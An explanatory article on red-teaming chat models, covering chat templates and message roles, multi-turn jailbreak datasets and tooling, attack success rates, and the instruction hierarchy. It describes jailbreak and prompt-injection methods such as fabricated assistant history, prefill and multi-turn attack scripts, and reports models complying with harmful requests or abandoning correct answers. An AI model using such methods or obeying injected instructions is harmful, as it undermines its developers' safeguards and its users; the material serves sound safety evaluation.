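# Multi-turn chat formats and message roles in red-teaming language models

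## What are message roles, and how does a chat become text a model reads?

Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it, so that its makers find weaknesses before someone exploits them. For chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, this mostly means sending the model conversations written to make it misbehave and then judging its replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. A prompt injection is an attack in which the model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model follows an instruction planted in the page. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in a prompt injection, though a single attack can be of both kinds.

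The model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. Where either attack can get in depends on that sequence, and the model can use only that sequence to work out who wrote which words.

### From a list of messages to a stream of tokens

In an example chat, the application first instructs the model to answer briefly. The user asks for the capital of Australia, the model replies that it is Canberra, and the user asks how far that is from Sydney. The application stores the chat as a message list, an ordered list in which each entry has a role (a label for whose words the message holds) and content (the words themselves). This list has four entries, with the roles system, user, assistant and user. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, so the chat has one finished turn and a second that has no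 reply yet.

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which hosts most openly published models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models in its guide *Chat templates*. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process formally. Given tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ yields a probability distribution $p_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})$ over its vocabulary. The software draws the next token $x_{n+1}$ from that distribution, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Because the model cannot take a list of messages as input, the list must first be flattened into a single sequence. The fixed pattern for doing this is called the chat template.

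ChatML, a template that OpenAI introduced in 2023, formats every message the same way. A control token marks the beginning of the message, followed by the name of the role, the content, and a control token that marks the end. The Canberra conversation therefore starts with a begin token, the word "system", the instruction to be brief, and an end token. The first question follows in the same format under "user", the answer under "assistant", and the question about Sydney under "user" again. The template then adds a begin token and the word "assistant", but no content or end token. Because the text ends with an unfinished assistant message, the natural continuation is a reply.

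Hugging Face warns that without that last addition, a model may do something strange, such as continuing the user's message instead of answering it.

For a conversation with a single user message, the formula that Jiang and colleagues give for the whole input amounts to

$$x = b \oplus r_u \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_a$$

Here $b$ is the begin token, $r_u$ the user's role token, $m$ the message, $e$ the end token and $r_a$ the assistant's role token, and the sign $\oplus$ joins sequences end to end. The Canberra conversation only makes this longer. With $r_s$ for the system role and $m_0$ to $m_3$ for the four messages, it becomes

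$$x = (b \oplus r_s \oplus m_0 \oplus e) \oplus (b \oplus r_u \oplus m_1 \oplus e) \oplus (b \oplus r_a \oplus m_2 \oplus e) \oplus (b \oplus r_u \oplus m_3 \oplus e) \oplus b \oplus r_a$$

An ordinary jailbreak changes only the user's $m$. Some attacks tamper with the other symbols, which the template is supposed to supply.

OpenAI (2025), the guide to the Harmony format, shows the tokens as numbers. Harmony is the template for the company's openly published gpt-oss models. Its begin token is number 200006, its end token is 200007, and token 200008 separates a message's header from its content. The guide prints a model's answer to "What is 2 + 2?" as 36 numbers. Seven are control tokens, 26 are the text of the answer and of the reasoning before it, and three are the labels "analysis", "assistant" and "final". The word "assistant" is number 173781, which is not among the special tokens that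 OpenAI lists. It is an ordinary word that serves as a role label because it comes directly after a begin token.

Templates differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share the same base model, but the first uses markers around the user's messages and none around the model's replies, while the second puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Hugging Face notes that using the wrong markers, or control tokens, would make such models perform drastically worse. Each model therefore ships with its template, which Hugging Face's library applies automatically.

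A template is a small program, and it can add words that nobody sent. If the first message does not have the system role, the sample template in AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a page for customers who bring their own models to Amazon's cloud, inserts a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. A red team that believes it is testing a model with no system prompt may therefore be testing one with a default prompt, and it could not tell from the message list alone.

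### Who writes each role

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out five message roles (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application. User messages hold what the end user typed, but OpenAI also describes the role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages are the output of a program. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the roles.

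A tool message reaches the model without any person having sent it. Suppose the geography application had offered the model a distance calculator. A system or developer message would list the calculator and describe how to call it. When asked the question about Sydney, the model would first write an assistant message addressed to the calculator, with the two cities as input. The application would run the calculation, append the result to the list as a tool message, and call the model again, which could then answer. Little can go wrong with a calculator, since it returns only a number, but a browser returns whatever a stranger chose to put on a web page, and that text also arrives as a tool message.

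The role names have changed, which matters when reading older tests. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) used "platform" for its own messages and described "developer" as the role formerly known as "system". OpenAI states in its interface reference that developer messages replace system messages from its o1 models onwards. The "system prompt" in a study of an older OpenAI model is therefore normally the application's instructions, which OpenAI would now label as developer text. In the gpt-oss models, the system message is limited to basic settings such as the model's identity, the date, the built-in tools and how much reasoning to do. Elsewhere, "system" still covers any standing instruction about how the model should act.

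Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead uses a separate system parameter outside the message list, and for a long time that was the only place for system text. An earlier edition of its interface reference, *Create a Message*, said that input messages had no system role, but that is out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), the company began accepting system messages inside the list on May 28, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Instructions that apply from the start still belong in the separate parameter, because a system message with content cannot be the first entry in the list. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives mainly cost as the reason for the new option. Editing the system parameter changes the beginning of the prompt, so the server can no longer reuse its stored processing of everything after it, whereas adding a message at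 the end leaves the earlier text intact.

Tool output is the other difference. The current edition of Anthropic's *Create a Message* instructs the client to return it as a marked block inside a user message, where OpenAI has a role of its own for it. The same piece of text can thus sit under different labels depending on whose model a red team is testing:

| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
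| The application's instructions | Developer message | System parameter, or a system message later in the list |
| What the end user typed | User message | User message |
| The model's reply | Assistant message | Assistant message |
| Output of a program the client ran | Tool message | Tool-result block in a user message |
| The model's reasoning | Analysis channel of an assistant message (gpt-oss) | Thinking block in an assistant message |

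Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and newer chat formats keep that reasoning separate from the reply. OpenAI's Harmony format does this with channels, which are labels that appear alongside the role in the header of an assistant message. The final channel holds the reply meant for the user, the analysis channel holds the reasoning, and the commentary channel mostly holds tool calls. OpenAI cautions developers against showing the analysis channel to users, because it did not train that text to the same safety standards as the final answer. A judge who reads only the final channel may therefore disagree with one who reads both about whether the model produced something harmful.

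Chat formats also tend to leave out earlier reasoning. Once a gpt-oss model has given its final answer, the client should delete the reasoning behind it before sending the next user message. If the model has stopped to call a tool, the client should keep the reasoning, since the model is still working. In the Canberra example, the model's input for the question about Sydney would include its earlier reply, "Canberra", but not the reasoning behind it.

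OpenAI states in the Model Spec that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. This is a fair description of the message list, but it is not quite true of the Harmony stream, where the model closes its reasoning with an end token, then writes a begin token and the word "assistant" before the answer. A model that can produce these tokens needs software that decides how to handle them.

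### How training gives the labels their meaning

During fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on conversations, which teaches it to treat the words after token 200006 as a message. Before fine-tuning, a base model has only learned to continue text from a very large collection, and it would treat a role label as another odd string. In Hugging Face's recipe, each training conversation first goes through the chat template, so the model learns from the same token pattern it will meet in use. After enough examples, the model continues an opened assistant message with a helpful reply in the assistant's manner. OpenAI describes the result as a model designed to play only one participant in the conversation, although it can still continue text of any kind.

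The model treats assistant text as its own earlier output, and user and tool text as coming from outside. It should treat system text, and developer text where the two are separate, as authoritative. Training also has to teach this, by rewarding the model for following the system message when the user's message conflicts with it. The intended order of authority, called the instruction hierarchy, puts system above user and user above tool output. OpenAI's documents differ on the lower end of this order. The Model Spec gives assistant and tool messages no authority, while the Harmony guide ranks assistant above tool.

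Anthropic explains message roles by who each message comes from. A user message counts as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator of the application, whose instructions take priority if the two conflict. Anthropic expects the model to follow whatever is in a system message, so it tells developers to keep web pages, retrieved documents and raw tool output out of system messages. Developers are therefore partly responsible for making the labels accurate. If a developer pastes a stranger's document into the system prompt, it is mislabeled as coming from the operator.

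A correct role label does not guarantee that a model will treat the text as intended. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection through tool results, and it reports that, as a side effect, these models can mistake a genuine system message placed right after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it. The documents describe the intended meaning of each role, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

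### Why the client resends the whole conversation

Many interfaces to chat models are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing of the conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default for Claude. To continue a conversation, the client (the application or a red team's script) adds the model's reply and the next user message to its own list of messages, then sends the whole list again, which is why the assistant appears to remember what was said earlier.

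The first request in the Canberra example contains one user message. The second contains that message again, the reply, and the new question. The request for turn $n$ contains $2n - 1$ user and assistant messages, besides any system text, so a ten-turn conversation ends with a request of 19 messages, and the ten requests together contain 100. In Anthropic's examples, a two-word greeting comes to 12 input tokens, most of them presumably from the template, and a request with that greeting, a one-word reply and a second question comes to 30.

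An assistant message in such a request contains whatever the client put there. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and OpenAI also lets developers send assistant messages that its model never generated. Developers use this to supply worked examples and to move conversations between systems. It also allows fabricated history, in which the client attributes to the target (the model under test) words it never wrote. Some models also allow prefill, in which the client writes the beginning of the reply and the model continues it.

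The client's freedom has limits. Anthropic's interface merges consecutive user messages, so a test that sends two in a row creates only one turn. The newest Claude models also have a check on reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the server rejects a request if the client edits an earlier message and then sends back a thinking block that Claude Fable 5.2 produced later in the conversation.

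Statelessness is also becoming less common. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic introduced message threads in beta, which let the server hold the conversation while the client sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Consumer products manage history in their own ways. In ChatGPT, a conversation can grow longer than the model can process. The product then shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. A tester who uses the ChatGPT website therefore has less control over the message list than one who sends requests through the developer interface.

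### Counting successes

Once a red team has sent its conversations, it needs a number. The usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the target's output counts as harmful under a stated rule:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of cases with a harmful output}}{\text{number of cases}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a team runs 40 conversations against a model, and the judge (the person or model that decides whether a reply is harmful) finds exactly one harmful reply in each of 6 conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) is 6/40, or 15%. If each conversation had five turns, the model wrote 200 replies, and a team that counted replies instead of conversations would report 6/200, or 3%, for the same behaviour. Jiang and colleagues divide by the number of input queries, which equals the number of cases in their single-turn tests but not in a multi-turn test, where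 one case contains several queries.

The rule for deciding which replies are harmful can change the figure just as much. The *ChatBug* experiments used 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and scored every reply in two ways. The first method counted a reply as harmful if it matched none of the stock refusals on a list. The second used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. For Google's Gemini Pro with no attack, the first method gave an ASR of 10.2% and the second 2.1%, or about 53 replies against 11. Newer models have since replaced Gemini Pro, but the gap has more to do with the scoring than with the model. The first method counts a reply as harmful even if it changes the subject or refuses in words missing from the list, while Llama Guard 2 usually doesn't.

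## How do red-team tests represent a conversation, and can a recording replace a live one?

A red team that breaks one model with a conversation usually wants to try the same conversation on the next model, so it has to decide what to save. It can save the questions, the questions and the answers, or only the goal and a method for reaching it. The choice matters because a chat model's reply depends on everything earlier in the message list. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, sets this out formally. At turn $t$ the attacker sends a message $q_t$, and the target $\mathcal{M}$ writes a reply $r_t$ that depends on $q_t$ and on the history $H_{t-1}$ of all earlier messages and replies. The new pair then joins the history:

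$$r_t \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The formats that red teams use differ in who supplies each $q$ and each $r$.

### Four formats for one conversation

The Canberra conversation, with its two questions and the answer between them, can serve as the example for all of them.

A user-only script holds the two questions and no answers. The testing software sends the first question, adds the target's reply to the message list, and then sends the second. Every target gets the same questions but builds up its own history. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used scripts of this kind to test 16 models on everyday tasks such as cooking, with photographs attached to many of the messages. The format's weakness is that the second question was written to follow a particular answer, "Canberra". If the target wrongly answers "Sydney", the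 second question, which asks for the distance from Sydney, no longer makes sense.

A full transcript also includes the assistant's answer. The client sends all three messages in one request, and the target writes only the last reply. In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI demonstrates this with a knock-knock joke in which the developer supplies both sides. A transcript is always coherent, but the target doesn't influence how the conversation reaches its last question. Even if the target would have refused the first request of an attack, the transcript still shows it helping.

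A flattened dialogue puts the whole conversation into a single user message, with the speakers' names as ordinary text. The chat template then wraps everything in one pair of markers, so the target model receives its earlier replies as part of the user's message instead of as its own turns. Some testers leave out the replies and merge only the user's messages into one request. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes a method called M2S that rewrites a multi-turn attack as a new single prompt. These changes in format can affect test results. When Deng and colleagues merged the messages of each DailySafe case, seven models handled more cases safely and nine handled fewer.

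Before a live exchange, the tester sets only a goal and some rules for writing the next message. If the target answers "Canberra", the tester asks about the distance. If it answers "Sydney", the tester asks it to check its answer. Two targets can therefore end up in quite different conversations.

| Format | What the tester fixes | What the target writes | Requests per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
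| User-only script | Every user message | Every reply | One per turn |
| Full transcript | Every message before the last reply | The last reply | One |
| Flattened dialogue | One user message containing the dialogue | One reply | One |
| Live exchange | The goal, the attacker's method and the budget | Every reply, which then shapes the next user message | One per turn, plus any retries |

User-only scripts, transcripts and flattened dialogues are all recorded tests, because their messages exist before the target runs. In a live attack, an adversary exchanges messages with the target as it runs.

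### How two datasets of recorded attacks came about

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) began as live attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) commissioned experienced red teamers to attack versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. The red teamers used a chat window and could choose between three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. They could not edit the model's earlier replies or write the beginning of a reply for it.

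For each harmful behaviour, one red teamer had 30 minutes. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second red teamer started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked the full successes, and if the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then classified the attempts the reviewers had approved. A smaller experiment on biosecurity knowledge had no time limit per attempt, was graded manually, and ended after 240 hours of work.

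The published dataset has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation. It contains only successful attacks, each labelled with its main tactic, the time it took, the temperature and the red teamer's comments. Before release, Li, Han and colleagues removed many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also deleted every model reply but kept the system and user messages.

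That last step turned live attacks into scripts that contain only the user's messages. A red teamer wrote the sixth message after reading the fifth reply, but anyone who replays the conversation sends it after a different fifth reply. Each attack in MHJ worked at least once on one hardened model, so if it fails on a new target, that model may be safer or the messages may no longer fit the replies.

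Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak* to provide a much larger collection of attacks than human red teamers could produce. From 14 existing datasets, they kept 3,010 harmful requests and 2,201 multi-turn attacks. They then trained three language models to turn a request into two to six user messages, all scripted in one go before any target had replied.

The next step was selection. Song and colleagues ran each script $s$ on a set $V$ of four small open models and scored the replies with a set $J$ of automated judges, each of which returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

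$$\text{ASR}(s) = \frac{1}{|V|\,|J|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_{j \in J} j\big(s, v(s)\big)$$

A script entered the dataset if this score reached 0.75 and the script stayed close enough in meaning to the original request. If a script scored lower but its results varied widely between models and judges, another language model rewrote it and it was considered again. The researchers discarded the rest, retrained the three generators on the scripts that had passed, and repeated the cycle. The finished dataset has 10,389 scripts for 2,665 distinct requests.

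MultiBreak includes only scripts that succeeded against four small models, so its success rates measure how well those attacks carry over to other models, not how often multi-turn attacks work in general. On GPT-4.1-mini, with Llama Guard as the judge, 74.8% of the scripts succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 40.2% for MHJ. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were much closer, at 80.4% and 70.1%.

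Song and colleagues also checked whether scripts written without seeing the target's replies still read as conversations. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the flow of each dialogue, scaled from 0 to 1. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, MultiBreak scored 0.947 and ActorAttack, a method that writes its messages live, scored 0.879. With Llama 3.1-8B as the target, MultiBreak scored 0.706 and ActorAttack 0.756. The scripts apparently flow about as well as live attacks, though the rating is a crude measure. RedQueen, a benchmark that fills in fixed templates, scored highest on both targets.

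### How testing tools store a conversation

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming, saves each piece of a message with its role, its original text, its position in the sequence and an identifier for its conversation. A tester can have PyRIT transform a message before sending it, for example by translating it, so the toolkit also saves the converted text. A replay needs this version because it is what the target received.

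PyRIT covers most of the formats. It offers several live attacks in which a second model probes the target turn by turn. Microsoft also lists Multi-Prompt Sending, which sends a predetermined sequence of prompts in one conversation. The toolkit can combine the two approaches, and Microsoft describes two functions for this. The first places a prepared conversation before a live request and checks the conversation's length against the attack's turn limit. The second generates the prepared conversation automatically. One model plays both the attacker and a simulated target, and the resulting dialogue becomes the history for the real target.

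In such a mixed test, the target has written only some of the assistant messages in its history. Microsoft's PyRIT therefore adds a role to the usual ones, "simulated_assistant", which marks replies that came from a prepared conversation. A reader of the stored record can then tell which replies the target wrote. Few published datasets have a comparable label.

Inspect is the evaluation framework of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The input for each test case is either a plain string or a list of chat messages. According to an older edition of the documentation, Inspect turns a plain string into one user message, so a tester who pastes in a whole dialogue turns it into a single user message, perhaps without meaning to. To run a full transcript, the tester has to supply a list of messages. A library from Posit, a data-science software company, produces such lists from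 real chats. It exports a finished conversation with the last reply as the reference answer and everything before it as the input.

With other tools, the tester never handles a message list. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner from NVIDIA. The user points it at a model and picks a ready-made probe, such as one for prompt injection. This is quick to set up, but whoever wrote the probe chooses the format, not the user.

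### What the message list leaves out

Two teams can replay the same recording on the same model and still run different tests, because the chat template may add text. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took questions and answers from an existing benchmark and continued the conversations. One of the conversations they print, with Llama 3.1-8B as the target, opens with a system message that is not in the benchmark and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and the current date as 26 July 2024. A similar conversation with Mistral-7B has no system message.

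A stale date probably does no harm in a question about a 2021 tennis final, but it could matter in a test that depends on recent events or on whether a law is in force. Huang and colleagues did not measure the effect.

A short system prompt can also be lost when a dataset is shared. Li, Han and colleagues report that the MHJ red teamers worked with a system prompt that told the model it was a helpful AI assistant. A team that replays only the user messages leaves out this instruction, which was present when the attacks succeeded. The problem is harder with a commercial product because the attacker usually cannot see the system prompt, as *MT-JailBench* assumes. The tester can then report only the product, version and date.

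The record should also include generation settings, for the same reason. Huang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Qwen3 models and cut off every target's reply at 128 tokens. With that limit, a model would pass if it wrote a long preamble before saying anything harmful.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the tester resets the conversation between trials, whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. Reports should also include the exact text that the chat template produces, which is not on the survey's list.

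### Do fixed test cases miss failures?

Huang and colleagues used three tasks to compare fixed test cases with methods that learn from the target. The first tries to make the target say that its correct answer was wrong. The second checks whether the target forgets a preference that the user stated earlier, such as a food allergy. The third is jailbreaking, with 574 harmful strings from AdvBench as the goals.

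Huang and colleagues sorted the methods into three families. Static methods use only prior knowledge, taking test messages from an existing benchmark or asking a language model to write them. Offline methods learn from a stored collection of the target's replies. To build one, they fed 140,000 real user conversations to each target and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to work out which message led to a given reply. Online methods learn by trial and error on the target. Qwen3-4B writes many candidate messages, the target answers them, and an automatic score rewards the candidates that came closest to the goal. Training then makes similar messages more likely. One variant writes a single message, and the other writes two, with the target's reply in between.

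Averaged over the five targets, which were Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, the success rates in percent were:

| Method | Retracting a correct answer | Forgetting a preference | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, existing benchmark | 4.4 | 25.0 | not tested |
| Static, written by a prompted model | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Offline | 10.4 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Online, one message | 41.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
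| Online, two messages | 38.7 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the online results as 45%, 19% and 77%, which are averages using the better online variant for each target. On the first task, the benchmark's cases, which date from February 2024, produced no failures on three of the five targets, while the online methods produced failures in a third to a half of the attempts on the same models. A tester using only the benchmark would have concluded that these models keep to their correct answers.

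The second task gave the opposite result, showing that old recordings can still be effective. The existing benchmark cases found failures 35% to 40% of the time on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, while neither online variant exceeded 25%. The existing cases did worse only on the two larger Qwen3 models. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, which says that static cases found few failures or none. There were only 20 cases, so 40% means eight failures and 5% means one.

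The study also does not quite compare recordings with live attacks. In the one-message variant, the conversation starts with the benchmark's question and, in most of the printed examples, the benchmark's answer. The trained model then adds one user message, so the finished test is a full transcript. Its advantage over the benchmark comes from thousands of earlier trials on that target. By Huang and colleagues' definition, an attacker that only reads the target's replies and adapts within the conversation is offline, and they did not test one. Their results support the claim that a test fitted to the target finds more failures than one fitted to an older model, whether or not anyone replies in real time.

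Fitting requires many queries, whereas writing a static case requires none. The online methods needed a few thousand queries for each target and goal. The offline method needed ten to a hundred times as many, but the same trained model then served all three tasks. Huang and colleagues think this method could be worthwhile for more than about a hundred goals.

The online methods also tended to rely on one tactic. Against Llama 3.1-8B, every message from the one-message variant said flatly that the answer was wrong and demanded that the model admit it. The 46% success rate on that target therefore reflects one weakness exploited many times. The benchmark's cases used several phrasings, and most of them failed. A team that wants a list of distinct weaknesses may find a high success rate less useful than it looks.

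These targets are small and no longer new. *MultiBreak* has some evidence on a stronger model, GPT-5. With Llama Guard as the judge, the MHJ scripts from 2024 succeeded on 8.7% of first attempts. Song and colleagues made 880 new scripts by running their selection process on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from the same company, and these succeeded on 32.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 42.2% and 54.9%. The new scripts succeeded more often under both judges, but how much effectiveness the old scripts had lost depends heavily on the judge.

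MultiBreak also compares its recordings with two live attackers, X-Teaming and ActorAttack. On GPT-4.1-mini, the recordings succeeded in 71.0% of cases, X-Teaming in 49.9% and ActorAttack in 38.0%. The recordings also had the highest success rate on Llama 3.1-8B. Each method had one attempt per request, but live attackers normally get several, and the recordings had already been through many trials on other models. The result shows that a well-chosen recording can beat a live attacker on its first try, but it is weak evidence about how recordings compare with a live attacker allowed several attempts.

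### How much do the earlier replies matter?

With a user-only script, each target model generates every reply itself, whereas a full transcript supplies the earlier replies. This difference matters little unless models' earlier replies affect their later ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using ordinary tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, through conversations in which a simulated user revealed the instructions bit by bit. They then replayed the same user messages with altered model replies.

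The simplest version replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But about a quarter of the outcomes changed among the 1,924 conversations graded only as pass or fail, where 303 of the 595 failures became passes and 195 of the 1,329 passes became failures. Scores on function-calling tasks rose by 0.223. Scores on coding tasks fell by 0.133, presumably because the earlier replies contained code that the model still needed.

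Some of those changes are noise, since the models did not always give the same answer to the same input, even at temperature 0. To separate this noise from the effect of editing the history, Li, Li and colleagues also regenerated the final answers in 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with the history unchanged. The edited histories still scored 0.358 higher than the unedited ones. These conversations had originally gone badly, so the figure is not necessarily typical.

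They also replaced one reply at a time, kept the user's later messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 151 of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one edit improved the result. But more than half of the individual edits changed nothing, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted its importance. A tester who reuses a transcript therefore cannot easily tell which reply will change the result.

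Li, Li and colleagues measured task performance, not refusals, so their numbers do not carry over to jailbreaks, but the mechanism does. Suppose someone recorded the Canberra conversation with a weak model that answered "Sydney", and a red team now gives the transcript to a strong model. The strong model would have got the first question right, but the transcript attributes the wrong answer to it, and it has to correct the mistake or go along with it. The test now measures how the strong model recovers from another model's error, and the score is weak evidence of what it knows about Australia.

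The same problem has higher stakes in attack transcripts. If the recorded model complied in the early turns, the target appears to have complied already, and a harmful last reply is partly due to those recorded replies. If the recorded model refused, the target may follow that example and look safer than it is. A user-only script avoids both distortions, but its messages may again not fit the target's replies. Some MultiBreak scripts end by thanking the target for its detailed information, regardless of what it said.

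A team with a full transcript can measure how much the recorded replies affect the results by running the user messages once with those replies and once with the target's own. If the results differ widely, the transcript's success rate is not an estimate of how the target behaves in a live conversation.

### What recordings offer in return

A recording lets the tester run a controlled experiment by changing one message and keeping the rest the same. Deng and colleagues did this with 60 DailySafe cases, editing one earlier user message in each so that it either kept a danger or removed it. In one case, the user asks about driving into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres. The user's earlier message gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in the dangerous version and 2.00 metres in the safe one. The final request, the images and the earlier replies were the same in both versions. Four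 models answered each version three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether they told the user to go ahead.

| Target | Told the user to proceed, danger present | Told the user to proceed, danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

All four models clearly used the earlier message rather than reacting only to the last request. They did not warn about everything, although they failed to give a go-ahead in 15% to 29% of the safe versions. In half of the pairs, the earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements. The gap between the versions was somewhat smaller in those pairs, at 57 to 66 percentage points, so the main finding does not depend on what the recorded replies said. A live exchange could not have produced this evidence, because the models' replies would have diverged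 after the edit, and so would the user's next messages. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* also relies on the rest of a recording staying fixed when one part is edited. It removes earlier history but keeps the attacker's later messages unchanged, to see how much of that history the attack needed.

The users in DailySafe have harmless aims, so the experiment tests whether a model notices danger rather than whether it resists an attacker. The same design would work for attacks, where a test could keep the final request fixed and change only an earlier message that reveals the user's purpose.

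Recordings also take little effort to reuse. Successful MHJ attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes each, depending on the defence, not counting failed attempts or reviewers' time. Li, Han and colleagues say human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. Replaying all 537 conversations on a new model takes 2,912 requests and no human time until someone has to judge the replies.

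Repeating a test reproduces only the tester's side of the conversation, so the results can vary. Deng and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times, and the share of cases that a model handled safely had a standard deviation of up to 3.6 percentage points between runs. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 92.7% and GPT-6 Sol at 92.5%, are therefore effectively tied.

Recordings have their clearest advantage in comparing models. *EvalSafetyGap* does not rank published multi-turn attacks by success rate because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. Using the same recording for every model removes the differences in requests and turns, though researchers still need to report the judge and the target's version. The comparison can still be unfair, because a script chosen for having broken Llama models may be harder on them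 than on other models.

A recorded test can therefore show that a target has a weakness, but not that it is robust. If the target gives harmful replies to a user-only script, no live attacker is needed to prove the weakness. If it resists, the script may have been written for another model, or may no longer fit the conversation after the first unexpected reply. Only a new attack on that target can distinguish these problems from real robustness. When such an attack succeeds, the red team should save the target's replies and the system prompt along with the user messages, so that it can check later whether an update has fixed the failure.

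## Do models give system, user and tool messages different authority?

Saving the system prompt with a recorded attack is worthwhile only if the model treats it differently from other messages. Developers intend models to do so, but models vary widely in how closely they follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages. In tests from 2026, some models almost always followed the higher-ranked instruction, while others followed a system message less often than the same words in a user message.

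### What the hierarchy requires

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the chat models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, because a sentence on a stranger's web page could steer the model as effectively as the developer's instructions. They proposed giving system messages the most authority, followed by user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

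The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower instruction aligned if it fits the rules and goals of the higher ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. A model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. If it can't continue the task while ignoring them, it should refuse.

Suppose a language school runs the geography application, and its system message tells the model to answer in French. A student asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "Answer in English." The question is aligned, but the instruction to use English is not, so the model should reply in French that the capital is Canberra. Replying in English would break the hierarchy, and refusing would be overcautious because the model can ignore the instruction and still answer the question. If the system message did not mention language, the student's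 instruction would be aligned and the model should reply in English. If the instruction came from a web page that the model had fetched, the model should ignore it whether or not the system message mentioned language.

The hierarchy is a defence against prompt injection, whether the user types the injection or a tool returns it, and against attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt. It is less suited to jailbreaks because, as Wallace and colleagues note, a jailbreak often contradicts no earlier instruction. When there is no system message, a harmful request from the user is the highest-ranked instruction, and the ranking alone gives the model no reason to refuse.

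### How developers train it

Wallace and colleagues created two kinds of training examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. In the language school's case, the training target would be the French answer to the plain question.

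They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main attack tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, worked much less well. However, the trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

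Wallace and colleagues excluded jailbreaks and some other attacks from training, yet the model's robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. This is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it seems, because they put the jailbreak text in the system message, which a model following the hierarchy would obey. Ranking the system message above the user message therefore can't explain the improvement. Training may instead have made the model more resistant to text that resembles an attack.

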